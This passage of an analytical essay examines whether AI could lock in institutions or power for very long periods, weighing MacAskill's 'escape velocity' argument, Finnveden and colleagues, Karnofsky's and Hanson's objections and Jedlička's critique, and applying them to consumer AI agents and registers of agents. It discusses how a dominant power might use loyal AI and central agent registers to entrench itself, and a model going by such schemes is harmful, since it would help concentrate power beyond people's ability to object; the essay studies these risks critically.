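In a footnote, MacAskill explains that a government has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk of losing power at each moment falls faster than 1/t, where t is the time that has passed. The government in the middle row just misses this condition, so it will eventually lose power, but it has a 19% chance of lasting a million years. Over the next century, the lower two rows differ little.

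The example assumes that a ruler can use each term in power to secure a longer one. Past rulers also tried to use their power to stay in power longer, and many failed quickly. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. MacAskill answers that these rulers didn't have AGI. The case for escape velocity is therefore only as strong as the case that AGI would let rulers succeed where earlier ones failed.

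### From a shopping agent to a permanent institution

Neither Finnveden and colleagues nor MacAskill claims that a family's choice between Muse and OpenClaw could start such a process. Several other things would have to be true for that to happen.

The architecture would have to survive until AGI arrived, or at least shape whatever replaced it. Nobody in this debate has shown that a consumer product could do either. MacAskill's closest example is the United States Constitution, which has helped preserve certain liberal values for more than two centuries. If the country then built AGI-enforced institutions around those values, its founders would have influenced the very long run without having AGI. So an early arrangement can matter without being permanent. But people revere the Constitution and build their government around it, and few would treat a consumer product that way.

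The company or government in charge would also have to become dominant, and this is the widest gap. Finnveden and colleagues assume a dominant institution, while MacAskill expects one to emerge because an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would put one country or alliance far ahead of the rest. In his account, power comes from leading in AI development. Ten million Muse accounts don't provide such a lead, although a successful fleet could help pay for the research. A government that could centrally stop everyone's agents would be closer to dominance than any agent company is.

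The most developed arguments concern motives and loyal AI. MacAskill cites a long history of rulers who suppressed their opponents, from medieval popes to Stalin, and infers that people will try to hold on to power if AI lets them. This is convincing for governments and ideological movements, but less so for companies, which will usually drop an architecture when another one earns more.

Each period of control would then have to make the next one easier. Finnveden and colleagues suggest this might happen because enforcing international agreements centrally, or vetting important AI systems continuously, has large fixed costs. Once a society has paid them, it may be cheap to make its institutions much more stable. A register of admitted agents is this kind of investment. Shops might build one to prevent fraud, and a later government could use it to exclude its opponents at little extra cost.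 Central coordination could therefore lead more directly to the process MacAskill describes than fleets or personal ownership could, though it would still need the dominance that he and Finnveden and colleagues have in mind.

People could also become less able to object, without anyone planning it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's idea of increasing returns to people who hand their work to AI. Each person's payoff is

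P/C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, n is the number of people who delegate, and r is what each of them adds to everyone else's payoff. Suppose P/C starts at 10 and undetected errors reduce it by 0.05 for each person who joins, while r is 0.1. By the time 100 people have joined, P/C has fallen to 5, but the payoff has risen to 15, so more people join. They may also lose the skill to judge the results. The formula explains how such a trap could form, but real people's skills might fade much more slowly, or hardly at all.

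Agents could also hold back changes in values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) used equations and simulations to study societies that use AI frequently. They warn of value lock-in when the AI doesn't adapt as people's norms change. A company can update the values of a whole fleet of agents, so this danger depends on whether it chooses to and whose values it follows.

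### Why early arrangements might not last

Sceptics about long-run influence argue that the effects of our actions eventually "wash out", making no predictable difference to how good the world is. Most of history seems to support them. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still settles in one slot. He is right that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval. But the comparison works only if something slows the wheel down, and he and his critics disagree about whether anything will.

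An effect can also matter for decades even if it eventually disappears. If fleets' early advantage shrank by only 2% a year, it would affect people for a generation but make no difference to the long-run future.

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could lead to extremely stable societies, but he considers this one of the weakest points in his case that this may be the most important century in history. *Weak point in “most important century”* lists sources of change that technology might remove, including death, the replacement of one generation by another, natural disasters and the limits of government control. Removing only one of these might add little stability. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

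Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to end competition between societies than any other source of change. Even a government with complete control at home could face an attack from abroad. Competition might stop if one society got far ahead, if the major powers divided up their territory, or if defence became much easier than attack. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, replied to an earlier book by MacAskill that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a reason to doubt that anything lasts forever, but it hardly affects the next million years.

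For AI agents, competition might replace the leading company without changing the architecture. Karnofsky describes a possible future in which societies keep competing, but the competition predictably favours the most productive and aggressive ones. Similarly, if companies that run fleets of agents can always outspend everyone else, OpenAI might overtake Meta and a newcomer might overtake OpenAI, but families still wouldn't own their agents.

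MacAskill summarized his essay in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*. One reader raised a related objection, that redesigning minds would be like faster evolution, so anyone who locked in their values would lose to people who could still change. This is a good objection as long as rivals exist. It fails if one power can prevent them from arising, so the dispute again depends on whether anyone will become dominant.

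*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) also describes a benign version of escape velocity, in which the country that leads in AI pauses development for a month and uses that month to decide whether it needs longer. Jacob Watts commented that it is less clear in this case why one pause should lead to a longer one, because people who stop to reflect may change their minds, while a ruler who wants power keeps wanting it. Watts added that writing a series of temporary constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could be a gradual form of lock-in. A one-year standard for agents could become locked in the same way if everyone kept renewing it because starting again was too much work.

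In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises a different group of forecasts, in which AI gradually takes over human roles until people lose control of society. He objects that two leading accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse, as if people would watch it happen without organising. As counterexamples, he cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812 and the American screenwriters who fought for limits on AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths.

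This is a serious omission in any forecast of a single worldwide outcome. If one region let families move their agents' memories and another didn't, people could compare the results, and the alternative would remain available. But resistance often fails, and Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also believes that early technical and legal choices, such as releasing a model's weights, leave lasting "foundational imprints" on AI. One of his examples suggests these imprints could last even longer than he implies. He credits an 1846 law with settling Britain's dispute over railway gauges, yet the Great Western didn't finish converting its track until 1892.

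### Years and generations of agents

A decade is a long time in AI. In 2023, agents completed only a small share of the tasks in the WebArena test, but by January 2026 the best agent completed more than 70%. When OpenAI launched Dots, it had already built a newer model than the one Dots runs on. If a new generation of agents arrived every six months, there would be twenty in ten years.

Faster AI progress could shorten lock-in if each new generation gives rivals another opportunity. Suppose every generation has a 5% chance of displacing the leading architecture. With a new generation every two years, the leader would have a 46% chance of lasting 30 years. With one every six months, it would have about a 5% chance of lasting that long. The faster AI improves, the less we can rely on the history of railways or keyboards to estimate how many years a technical lead will last.

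Laws, contracts and habits don't speed up in the same way. Ten months after suing Perplexity, Amazon was still revising its complaint, and during that time several companies had launched new consumer agents. Fast progress can even make shared standards harder to change, because more people build on them before anyone finds their faults. MCP, for example, had thousands of servers within about a year of its release.

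Cheap AI labour should make it easier to replace old systems. Suppose 70% of the cost of moving to a new payment scheme is software work, and the rest is negotiation, official approval and staff training. If AI makes the software work ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 63%. Even if the software work were free, 30% of the cost would remain. Agents that translate between incompatible systems could also save some of the software work. AI is therefore likely to weaken lock-in that comes mainly from technical effort, but it may have much less effect where switching needs everybody's agreement. Established companies will also have cheap AI labour, and can use it to copy a rival's improvements or tie their products together more closely.

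AI might shorten lock-in at first and lengthen it later. MacAskill's argument, as condensed in a comment on the same summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that institutions change largely because technology, the economy and the population change. On this argument, AI will speed up these changes for a while, but eventually they will slow down, and institutions will then change more slowly too. If so, the arrangements in place when the slowdown begins will last the longest.

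The slowdown could come within a few decades, since MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts in the next ten years at more than one in three. But it might come much later or not at all. Few of today's agents are likely to be running by then, but a register of agents or a government's power to stop them might still exist.
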